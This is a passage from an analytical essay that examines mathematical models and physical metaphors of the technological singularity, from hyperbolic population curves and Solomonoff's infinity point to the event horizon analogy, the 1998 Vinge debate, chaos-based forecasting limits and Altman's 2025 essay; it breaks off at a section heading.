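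However, the same curve did not hold for the full two thousand years. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, with its own singularity in the year 3130. Von Foerster and his colleagues had boasted that Charlemagne, with their equation and the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. By Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster in 1700 would have been about eleven centuries off, because the earlier data contained no sign of the Industrial Revolution. After 2000 the data depart from the curve again, in the opposite direction.

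Even in the centuries where the curve fits well, the data don't determine the date precisely, because a forecaster can change it and compensate by changing the exponent. In a 2001 paper on population and economic growth, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried the years 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko argues that these are all close enough to 1 to count as the same simple hyperbola. In a web demonstration, *End of the world in 2026?*, readers can try 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also looks reasonable by eye.

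Johansen and Sornette found that world population, economic output and stock-market indexes had all grown faster than exponentially. They fitted each to a power of the time remaining before a critical date, and in some fits added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. The results were compatible with a shared date of 2052, give or take ten years. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes them as saying that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime." Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, and took this as a sign that the transition had begun.

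This is partly correct. If a growth law gives infinity in 2052, the law has to fail before 2052. But the mathematics doesn't determine how long before, or what will replace the law. For population, the change began about sixty years before the predicted date and was mostly a shift to smaller families. Johansen and Sornette can count that as a change of regime, but they could equally have counted a famine or the arrival of superhuman machines. Because the forecast fits all of these outcomes, it is very little evidence for any one of them.

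Yakovenko's own, riskier forecast rounds off the hyperbola, replacing the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The figure of 8.3 billion for 2026 is already above that peak. He used World Bank counts, which run slightly lower, but the population was growing by about 70 million a year, so those counts would soon pass his peak too. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

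### An infinity point for artificial intelligence

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, applied the same kind of growth to AI in 1985. He called the date when his equations diverge the "infinity point." In Kendiukhov's summary, the model tracks the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. That size depends on how much money goes into AI each year and how much computing power a dollar buys.

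Cheaper computers alone would give only rapid growth. The infinity appears when the community also makes computers cheaper, so that a larger community brings faster improvement. A simple version of this loop takes two equations. Let $C$ be the size of the community, $p$ the computing power per dollar, and $R$ and $b$ constants:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = Rp \qquad\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = bCp$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $dp/dC = bC/R$, so $p$ rises with the square of $C$. Put that back into the first equation, and it becomes

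$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \text{constant} + \frac{b}{2}C^2$$

This has the same square as the worked example, and it also diverges at a definite date. Neither equation would do so alone.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) calls a related argument "Solomonoff's law" and considers it the most compelling case for a singularity. He quotes a version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as capable as people take over the research. After two years their speed doubles. They now do two years of work in one, so the next doubling takes one year. The doublings after that take six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years.

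The argument assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. Suppose that every doubling also requires six months to build and install the new chips, however fast the thinking is. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, approaching but never falling below six months. Speed no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but it still grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about six months, and multiplies roughly 4,000 times in the first ten years.

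Kendiukhov models a single quantity, the level of AI ($x$), which he measures by processor speed. While people do the engineering, AI grows exponentially, doubling every 18 months. Once AI matches human ability, it takes over the engineering, and its growth rate changes from $kx$ to $kx^2$. If machines start at a hundredth of human ability, they take about ten years to catch up and then only 2.2 more to reach infinity. He offers these numbers as an illustration, which is sensible because the estimates he cites of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of more than 300 billion.

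More seriously, as he points out himself, the record so far cannot confirm the second stage, because exponential growth under human engineers is compatible with any growth law afterward. If better engineers speed up progress only in proportion to the logarithm of their ability, his equations give faster-than-exponential growth that is still finite at every date. The infinity therefore comes from an assumption about feedback in AI research for which the model provides no evidence.

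### Exponentials have no special date

The best-known graphs of the technological singularity are by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains many charts of computing power and other technologies, and predicts the singularity for 2045. His main curves are exponential or double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and neither kind becomes infinite at any finite time. Hutter, who is otherwise sympathetic, warns that the plots also depend on which data Kurzweil selected.

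In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that the function $1/(1-t)$ has a singularity at $t = 1$, whereas $2^t$ has none, and that many proponents argue only for something like $2^t$. He adds that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale of measurement. If intelligence grows exponentially on the usual scale, it grows linearly on a logarithmic one, and nobody has established which scale is right.

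Hyperbolic growth still becomes infinite on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, the logarithm of the hyperbola also becomes infinite in year 50. A more drastic change of scale, to $x/(1+x)$, would remove the infinity, because that quantity rises smoothly to 1 in the same year. The date would still be year 50, so Walsh's second point is a weaker objection to predictions of a finite-time singularity than to predictions of exponential growth.

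Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote an essay in 2006 with the title *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that an exponential has no special date, because it looks the same from every point along it. The algebra is short:

$$e^{k(t+s)} = e^{ks}\,e^{kt}$$

Moving $s$ years along an exponential curve is equivalent to multiplying the vertical axis by a constant. On a chart of several centuries of 2 percent growth ending today, about half of the total rise takes place in the last 35 years, so the curve looks flat in the past and steep near the present. A chart with the same growth rate and length ending in 1800 would look exactly the same.

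This is a very good argument against reading a date from the shape of an exponential. It does not affect hyperbolic growth, whose date stays the same however one draws the chart. It also does not rule out a date set by a threshold rather than by the curve itself. A savings account at fixed interest has no special date either, but on some particular day the balance will be enough to buy a certain house. Kurzweil's 2045 is such a date. He says growth will still be finite then, and he chose the year because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

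Thresholds like this need their own justification. If capacity doubles every year, it reaches a threshold of a million about ten years before it reaches a threshold of a billion.

Walsh also expects diminishing returns, and his example is the halving sequence that counted against Good's argument. The same sum produces Solomonoff's infinity, so the outcome depends on which quantity halves. Progress continues forever but stays below a ceiling if each gain is half the last and takes equally long, whereas it becomes infinite by a fixed date if each doubling takes half as long as the last. Walsh disputes runaway growth but accepts that superhuman AI will arrive, and in 2016 he thought it was 30 or 40 years away.

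### Resistive terms and S-curves

Gregory Benford, with whom Vinge agreed in 1998, objected more generally that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term." He meant that nothing works perfectly, and breakdowns and failures of power or support will interrupt any runaway growth.

In the worked example, a resistive term might look like this:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.02\,x^2 - 0.0002\,x^3$$

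The new term is tiny at first. It grows faster than the old one, though, and cancels it when $x$ reaches 100.

| Year | Without resistance | With resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 49 | 50 | 19 |
| 50 | Infinite | 28 |
| 55 | No value | 99.8 |
| 60 | No value | 100 |

So Benford is right that such a term removes the infinity. The web page *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* makes a similar change to von Foerster's equation and gets a reasonable-looking fit to the actual population.

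Some kinds of resistance, however, are too weak to prevent this. If breakdowns destroy 1 percent of $x$ each year, the equation becomes $dx/dt = 0.02x^2 - 0.01x$, and growth still becomes infinite, but in year 69 instead of year 50. Losses of 3 percent a year would outweigh growth from the start, and $x$ would shrink. To stop a runaway that is already under way, a resistive term has to grow faster than the runaway does. Losses from occasional power failures may not grow that fast, but the resistance from physical limits eventually does, since a finite amount of matter can hold only a finite computer.

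The physicist Theodore Modis, who has used growth curves for business forecasting, makes resistance the normal case. He has argued since the early 2000s that natural growth follows S-curves. The standard S-curve solves the logistic equation, which Pierre Verhulst proposed for populations in the nineteenth century:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx\left(1 - \frac{x}{M}\right)$$

where $M$ is the ceiling. While $x$ is small the bracket is nearly 1 and growth looks exponential. It is fastest at half the ceiling and slows after that. On this view, Kurzweil has mistaken the lower half of an S for a curve that goes up forever.

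The history of population since 1960 supports Modis fairly well, as does the general rule that nothing physical grows without end. But an S-curve is hard to use for prediction, because early data give almost no information about the ceiling. When $x$ is at 1 percent of the ceiling $M$, a quantity that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year grows by 1.98 percent. No real data on technology are precise enough to reveal the difference. Modis can be confident that the curve will bend, but much less confident about when. Kurzweil replies that each technology does follow an S-curve, and that a new one takes over as the old one flattens, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. This has happened repeatedly in computing, but whether it continues depends on future inventions and cannot be determined from a curve.

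### Finite growth can still be very fast

The usual reply to all these objections is that growth need not be infinite to transform the world. Vinge denied that anything becomes infinite. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict sense, but he thinks this makes little difference, because today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would come reasonably close to one.

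The worked example partly supports him. With resistance, $x$ takes about 46 years to rise from 1 to 10, then fewer than 8 to rise from 10 to 99. People living through those 8 years might not care much that the curve was about to level off. The timing also depends little on the ceiling. Without resistance, the hyperbola passes 100 half a year before the infinity and a million less than half an hour before it. So the date of the infinity is a good estimate of when the quantity reaches its ceiling, wherever the ceiling is, provided the growth law holds nearly all the way up. Human population did not meet this condition, since it stopped following its law decades before the date of the infinity and far below any physical limit.

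Growth can also speed up greatly without following a hyperbola at all. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who describes history as a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. If superhuman machines caused another jump of that kind, Hanson suggests, the economy might double every month, or even every week. Monthly doubling would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year, and no equation in the series would contain an infinity. (Two earlier jumps are a small sample from which to predict the size of a third.)

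The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) uses Hanson's idea differently. In *1960*, he argues that von Foerster's singularity was canceled in that year. For most of history, a growing population produced more inventions, which in turn supported more people. This loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. Alexander thinks AI might restore it by turning money into researchers without the need for population growth. His explanation at least identifies what would have to change for hyperbolic growth to resume, which a fitted curve cannot do.

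Under this reply, however, a forecaster has to say what is growing, because a finite increase matters only if the quantity does. Someone who predicted an infinity would hardly need to, since it would overwhelm any scale of measurement. At the rate of Moore's law that Walsh gives, a doubling every two years since 1975, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a thousandfold in the first twenty years and another thousandfold in the next twenty. Computers changed a great deal in both periods, and historians can describe both without trouble.

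## The event horizon as a limit on prediction

*Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) divides writers on the technological singularity into three groups and names one after the event horizon. The Event Horizon school, with Vinge as its advocate, starts from the observation that human brains have produced all technology so far. Its core claim, in Yudkowsky's account, is that if technology improves on those brains, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart as that mind, so the future after one is created is "absolutely unpredictable."

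Yudkowsky described this view but didn't hold it. He belonged to the school that expects Good's intelligence explosion, and he thought the strong claims of the three schools tended to contradict each other. For instance, someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will have built, which is impossible if the event horizon school's strong claim is true.

He doesn't mention black holes, so the comparison appears only in the school's name. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, says explicitly that nobody can see beyond the technological singularity, just as nobody can see beyond a black hole's event horizon.

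### Predicting moves and predicting results

The argument for the strong claim is easiest to follow in chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play them yourself and be as strong as Deep Blue. You aren't that strong, so you can't always predict them. In the same way, anyone who could predict everything a superintelligence did would be a superintelligence.

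This is a good argument for a smaller conclusion. You will sometimes fail to predict Deep Blue's move, but it doesn't follow that you always will. When Kasparov takes a queen and only one piece can take back, a beginner knows what is coming. The argument also concerns moves, and the result of a game is often much easier to foresee. Chess federations rate players on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, in which the stronger player's expected share of the points is

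$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a point.

| Difference in rating | Expected share for the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

As the skill gap widens, a weak player watching the game gets worse at guessing the moves and better at guessing the result. LessWrong makes the same point about superintelligence. If we can predict its goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we don't know how.

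That reply is weaker outside chess. We know from the rules of chess what both players want, but we have no comparable way to know what a superintelligence would want. Chess also has only three possible results, so a correct forecast that White will win covers everything that counts in the tournament. With a superintelligence, the method can matter even when we know the goal. If we knew that it had set out to end malaria, we could predict the end of malaria without knowing whether it would use a vaccine, exterminate mosquitoes, or move everyone out of the tropics, and people would care a great deal which one it chose.

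### What the horizon hides

None of this reasoning uses a black hole, and the physics turns out to be a poor match for it. A horizon blocks signals but not calculation. For example, general relativity sets a limit on how long a traveler can last between crossing the horizon of a non-rotating black hole and reaching the singularity:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{\pi G M}{c^3}$$

An object that crosses the horizon of a black hole with the mass of the Sun reaches the singularity within about 15 millionths of a second. For the black hole at the center of our galaxy, which has roughly four million times that mass, the limit is about a minute. Calculating these times is a standard exercise for students, even though no one has ever received a measurement from inside a black hole.

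Writers on superintelligence have sometimes missed that physics can predict what happens to something crossing an event horizon. *FAI FAQ draft what is the singularity*, a proposed answer for a list of common questions about AI, credits Vinge with comparing superintelligence to an event horizon beyond which physics can no longer make predictions. A reader objected that physics can predict the crossing "with any desired accuracy."

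The reader's objection weakens the analogy more than it may seem to. Forecasters never receive signals from the future, whether or not superintelligence is coming. All their forecasts are calculations from what people know now, and an event horizon blocks signals without preventing such calculations.

Black holes are unusually easy to describe from outside. A full description of a star would include its composition, how its temperature varies with depth and how its gas churns. According to general relativity, a black hole that has settled down has only three properties that an outside observer could measure: mass, spin and electric charge. Physicists say that black holes "have no hair". Two stars with quite different compositions can therefore collapse into black holes that no outside measurement could tell apart. This result assumes that gravity and electromagnetism are the only long-range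 influences, and theorists have constructed exceptions that involve other kinds of field. Taken literally, the analogy implies that the world after superintelligence should be simpler to forecast than the present one.

The horizon may even protect prediction outside it. General relativity has no rule for what comes out of a singularity, so physicists could not predict events anywhere that signals from a naked singularity, one without a horizon, reached. In 1969 Roger Penrose proposed the cosmic censorship conjecture, which holds that when matter collapses under realistic conditions, any singularity it forms is hidden behind a horizon. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and in the early 1990s computer simulations produced naked singularities from very finely adjusted starting conditions. Stephen Hawking, who had bet two colleagues that naked singularities cannot form, conceded in 1997 and then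 made a new bet that excluded such special cases.

Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, also relies on Hawking in *The Singularity*, published in his book *The Clock of the Long Now* (Brand, 1999). To explain the metaphor, Brand quotes Hawking's remark that at the center of a black hole the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down. In the next sentence of *A Brief History of Time*, Hawking adds that this breakdown does not affect observers who stay outside the black hole, because no signal from the singularity can reach them.

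A physical analogy for the strong claim would have to involve something whose behavior no theory predicts and whose products reach everybody. If physics has such a thing, it is a naked singularity, which has no event horizon to stop its products from reaching outside observers.

### Who stays outside

An event horizon limits what people outside it can see. Someone who falls in feet first can still see their own feet, and light from outside still reaches them from behind. They cannot see the singularity, but only because it lies in their future.

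If humanity lives through the creation of superintelligence, it is in the position of the person falling through the horizon. Vinge's 1993 essay uses both this position and that of a distant observer. He wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future," which suggests a view from a distance, and in the next paragraph he described humanity sliding "toward the edge." Like everyone at all times, people on the slide don't know what will happen to them next.

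Gregory Benford's 1998 version does include people who stay outside. He expected most of humanity to take no part in the technological singularity. A small group might go "beyond our horizon," and everyone else would barely notice. But he also thought this group would still need other people to command physical power, and would have to protect itself from their envy. If so, the two groups would interact a lot, with each affecting the other, and the small group would not be behind a horizon. Vinge replied that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure, which would make Benford's picture more like a black hole.

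Brand also describes a society split between people who ride each new technology over the horizon and disappear from view, and people left behind who feel its pull but can no longer see it. This matches the physics, since an object outside a black hole does feel its gravity. The same article's image of a traveler stretched "like taffy" by the pull of the singularity is less accurate. The stretching is real, but its strength at the horizon depends on the size of the black hole. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, the difference in pull between head and feet would be about two billion times the Earth's gravity. At the horizon of the black hole in the center of our galaxy, it would be about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, too little for the traveler to feel.

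### Kurzweil's opposite conclusion

Ray Kurzweil used the same comparison but concluded that we can reason about what lies beyond the singularity. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he agrees that it is hard to see past the event horizon of the historical singularity. He asks how brains that perform at most $10^{19}$ calculations per second could imagine what a civilization that performs $10^{60}$ will think and do in 2099. But people have learned about black holes without going inside one, and he believes human thought is powerful enough to do something similar for the future.

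A year later Kevin Kelly argued that an exponential curve has no special date. Kurzweil (2006) relied on the horizon again in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, writing that the metaphor refers to the event horizon and not to a point of infinity.

Kurzweil is closer to the physics than the Event Horizon school is, because astronomers do reason about places they cannot observe. They have good grounds for doing so because their equations have passed many tests outside black holes, from the orbits of planets to the gravitational waves from colliding black holes, and show no sign of failing at the horizon. Kurzweil has no equations of that quality for civilizations. His version of the analogy reasonably supports the claim that we can know about places we cannot visit, but it does not show that his own forecasts are any good.

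He also suggests that we could see inside through Hawking radiation, a faint glow that black holes should give off, which he says probably carries information about the inside in coded form. Many physicists now agree that the information comes out, though they disagree about how. The radiation would be of little use to an observer, however. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero and would take around $10^{67}$ years to evaporate. The physicist Don Page calculated in 1993 that almost no information would emerge until about halfway through that time. Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on the radiation, since the ability to calculate is enough.

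Kurzweil's question about 2099 also contains the contradiction Yudkowsky complained of. He asks how we could imagine what that civilization will do, just after estimating its computing power to the nearest power of ten.

### The debate of 1998

Critics attacked Vinge's idea of an unknowable future well before Yudkowsky or Kurzweil wrote about horizons. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity because he thought conversations on the subject wandered too much. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the email list of the Extropians, who hoped that technology would free people from most of their natural limits.

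One difficulty was that the word had several meanings. The Australian writer Damien Broderick reported three that Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of humanity, had distinguished:

- In the *Transcension*, people become something more than human, by improving themselves or by moving their minds into computers, and the result is completely different and unknowable.
- The *Inflexion Point* is the moment when progress is at its fastest, halfway up an S-curve, and begins to slow.
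- The *Wall*, or *Prediction Horizon*, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much of what is happening because it has become too strange.

Broderick warned that the Wall, a limit on what forecasters can predict, looks like the Transcension, a change in the world itself, only because of our ignorance. A medieval farmer could have predicted almost nothing about the twentieth century, but people in that century still needed food and were still subject to the laws of physics.

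Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas. He said that discussions of it tend to end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about such a world, much as religious believers end an inquiry with the will of God, and that many people come away feeling helpless. Sandberg's *Transhuman Page*, a collection of links, quotes a glossary that defines the singularity as a black hole with gravity so strong "that no light can be shed on what lies beyond it." The definition relies on a pun between physical light, which a black hole traps, and "shedding light" in the sense of explaining something.

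The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to remove unpredictability from the definition. He distinguished three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that the future becomes unpredictable. In his view the first two could be true without the third, and including the third in the definition "really does tend to create a mental block." Unpredictability here means that knowledge of the later world is impossible to get, which is a much stronger claim than that we don't have any. Someone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because no action now would have foreseeable consequences afterward.

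Bostrom then predicted, fairly confidently, that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought economics could be used to predict some of their behavior. He also thought more detailed forecasts might be possible, since people will create the superintelligence and can influence what it values. The future may then contain a small number of "tracks," each leading to a world with as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values. This resembles the no-hair result more than a horizon, because the superintelligence's initial values determine the final state and most other details have no effect on it.

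How much anyone can learn from this depends on whether they know the superintelligence's values. Bostrom assumed that it would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence that wanted to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. If its creators did make a mistake, the future would still follow a set course, but forecasters would probably predict the wrong one. He admitted that even if they knew the right values, it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy those values, or to imagine what living in that world would feel like.

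Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, thought it was ridiculous to call the future completely unpredictable, because that would mean we can't favor any outcome over any other. An event is predictable to some extent if we have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Nobody was certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, for example, but Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole. At the very least, physics rules some things out. Relativity makes it very unlikely that any machine will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Existing theories may therefore imply limits on future technology. Nielsen conceded that these limits are arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say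 about politics or the economy.

In his own comment, Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison, in which superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The comparison assumes that any creature is baffled by those far more intelligent than itself. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they apparently can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, and also have language, logic and a growing science of minds. He noted that people had learned a lot about quantum computers in only a few years of serious study, and that a group can understand things that no single member does. He thought our view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual," rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

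On the email list, the programmer Hal Finney gave the animals more credit. An insect presumably doesn't understand anything, but its instincts contain a simple model of the world in which a human is a large thing to avoid. This model works well enough that butterflies escape from people, and lice and cockroaches thrive among them. So we might correctly predict a few things about superhuman minds without understanding them. But our predictions could miss serious dangers, just as a butterfly's instincts don't warn it that somebody is about to drain its marsh.

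Vinge noted that most people he had talked to before doubted that machines could ever equal humans, whereas these commentators mainly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He accepted the Wall as part of what he had meant by "singularity." He had no "killer argument" against Hanson about the goldfish. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but Hanson's view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Vinge suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath it. He also said that if the transition was slow, thinking about what superhumans would be like would be "a matter of life and death."

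This mostly satisfied Hanson. In a message of 7 September he wrote that it was hard to object much to the milder wording, since most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be hard to imagine after another billion years of technology. But Vinge believed that such a change would take only a few years once superhuman AI appeared, so Hanson asked for arguments about timing. He got few, and nine days later he gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

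Vinge's concession also leaves the event horizon analogy with very little explanatory value, because understanding comes in degrees, while an object is either inside a horizon or outside it. Hanson's fog is a better image, since fog hides distant things more than near ones and has no edge.

### Acting as if the future were unknowable

Brand was more interested in how the expectation of a technological singularity was already affecting people than in whether it would occur. By 1999, he wrote, people were talking about the near future in months and the distant future in years, when they had once talked about the near future in years and the distant future in decades or centuries. They treated anything beyond the imagined horizon as unknowable. Under those conditions, speed becomes glamorous, and behavior that might once have looked reckless counts as "swift and decisive action."

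He offers no evidence apart from his own observation, and the effect could easily go the other way, as when a driver slows down in fog. Bostrom's argument may explain why some people speed up instead. The driver assumes that braking will help, but someone who thinks that nothing done now has foreseeable effects beyond the singularity has no reason to be careful about what happens there. Brand himself doesn't believe the future is unknowable in this sense. He hopes humanity will dodge the singularity, and suggests warning people early and starting to build in "correctives," which would be pointless if nobody could foresee their effects.

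### Horizons that move

An ordinary horizon, the kind that a sailor sees, moves away as the sailor approaches. It is also farther away for someone higher up. At height $h$ above the sea, the distance to it is about

$$d = \sqrt{2Rh}$$

where $R$ is the radius of the Earth. A person standing on a beach can see for about 4.7 km, and somebody at the top of a 100-meter tower for about 36 km.

In an exchange on the Extropians list on 16 September 1998, Michael Lorrey argued that the technological singularity is a horizon that will always be in the future, because people will become more intelligent as they approach it and will be able to imagine more. He added that some people alive in 1998 would already find the internet incomprehensible, and that from their point of view the members of the list were past the horizon. A member who signed himself den Otter replied that if the singularity begins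 when superintelligence appears, it is a real event with a fixed date. He also thought Lorrey's example was too mild, because everyone alive belongs to the same species, whereas a superintelligence would be completely alien.

These positions are compatible, since Lorrey was describing what people can foresee and den Otter was describing something that happens. But Lorrey's version holds only if the observers keep climbing. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate, thought that much of the supposed singularity was a matter of perspective, because progress looks bewildering to anyone who imagines watching it while standing still. He thought the people causing it would probably be able to follow it. Alexander Chislenko proposed the name "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer at a particular position.

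A black hole has one horizon that appears to recede as an observer falls in and another that the observer actually crosses. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, suggests that Kurzweil's singularity is really an event horizon, and that to an observer falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down. This correctly describes what the observer sees. The blackness stays below them all the way, even after they cross the actual horizon, which they do at a definite time by their own clock.

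One objection to any horizon analogy is that the future has always been hard to predict. When a member of the list called the singularity a prediction horizon in July 1998, another replied that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898 either. So the claim must be that superintelligence makes the future harder to predict than usual. *Singularity: Nothing Unusual Except For Global Suicide*, the abstract of an unpublished article on the site Science 2.0, rejects this claim. According to the abstract, intelligent machines will evolve together with their surroundings, as everything else has, and evolution gives no reason to expect a new kind of unpredictability. This is reasonable if the surroundings can keep up, but Vinge expected machines to change much faster than anything around them, and the abstract does not address that possibility.

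### Chaos

Chaotic systems give "harder to predict" an exact meaning. In such a system, a small error in the starting measurement grows exponentially. An error that begins at $\delta_0$ becomes $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. If a forecast is useless once its error reaches $\Delta$, then it is good for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

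Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the forecast only a little. Making $\delta_0$ ten times smaller adds $2.3/\lambda$ to its range, however good the measurements were to begin with.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems, and that a temperature forecast is useless when it is off by 5 degrees.

| Error in the first measurement | Range of the forecast |
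|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 11 days |
| 0.01 degrees | 18 days |
| 0.001 degrees | 25 days |

Each tenfold improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by another 6.6 days. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features such as single clouds double within hours and then spread to larger ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in 1969 that even the largest weather patterns would be unpredictable more than a few weeks ahead, however good the measurements became.

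Each limit of this kind applies to one sort of forecast. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day next July, but they can say that July there will be warmer than January. Errors in predicting the planets' positions follow the same formula but grow much more slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 meters today would grow to 150 million kilometers, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years, but astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

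The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had a similar idea in the nineteenth century. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples of "singular points," which include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and a spark that sets fire to a forest. On a watershed between two valleys, he wrote, an imperceptible deviation decides which one we descend into, and prediction becomes impossible. This is only a partial failure of prediction, though, because a traveler on the ridge can see both valleys. Bostrom's tracks are similar, in that we might know the few places where history could end up and still be unable to say which it will be.

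Chaos also suggests a sensible version of Vinge's claim. A reader of the FAQ draft asked whether the horizon might be the range of useful forecasts shrinking over time, and why it should be expected to keep shrinking. Suppose that superhuman machines made everything in some part of history happen ten times faster. Errors would also grow ten times faster, so $\lambda$ would be ten times larger and $T$ ten times smaller. Forecasts that used to be good for twenty years would be good for two. People would find this very disorienting, but there would be no wall, and they could still predict the next two years about as well as they had once predicted the next twenty. Nobody knows $\lambda$ for politics or technology, or whether errors there grow exponentially at all. Meteorologists know it for the weather because every day they compare their forecasts with what happened.

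## The event horizon as a point of no return

Nothing inside an event horizon can leave or send a signal out. In physics these are the same fact, because a returning traveler would be a signal. In history, being unable to foresee an outcome is separate from being unable to turn back. A government may see clearly that a war will ruin it and have no way to end the war, and someone may have no idea how a new job will turn out but be free to quit.

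Vinge, Brand and Kurzweil used the horizon mainly to describe the limits of foresight. In 2025 two heads of AI companies also used the image, and most readers took them to mean a point of no return. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes a post of 23 February 2025 by Elon Musk, who runs xAI: "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Taken literally, nobody could stay there, because only light aimed straight outward can remain at a horizon. In June, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

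Reporters disagreed about what he meant. AI News (2025) took it to mean that there is "no turning back." Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Klainerman combines the two, treating the horizon as a point of no return that we cross when a system can improve itself without help. The two readings are different claims, because a process can begin and still be easy to stop.

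### Altman's evidence

Altman never explains the phrase, so a reader has to work out its meaning from what he offers in support.

He starts by writing that existing AI systems are smarter than people in many ways and greatly increase their users' output. He thinks the part of the work least likely to succeed is done, because the hard-won insights behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models will take the field very far.

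Altman then describes a feedback loop in research. Scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive, and some of them work on AI. If researchers could do ten years of work in a year, or in a month, progress would be much faster. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and grants that it isn't the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved. He adds two more loops. Income from AI pays for data centers, which run more AI. And after people have built the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, the robots might run the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots.

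He can't mean that the future is hidden, because the essay is full of forecasts. He expects systems that reach new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027. Near the end he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit."

The essay also seems to contradict its first sentence, which says we are past the event horizon. Altman describes progress as an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve," and Kevin Kelly argued that such a curve has no special date that could mark a boundary. But a traveler's path through an event horizon is also smooth, so Altman can consistently say that progress is smooth and that we have crossed one.

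Another of his remarks fits the physics less well. "From a relativistic perspective," he writes, "the singularity happens bit by bit," and the people living through it will find it manageable. Near a black hole, only distant observers see the fall slow down. They see a falling clock tick more and more slowly as it nears the horizon, while its light reddens and fades, and they never see it cross. A person falling in with the clock notices no slowing and soon dies.

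### What a traveler would notice

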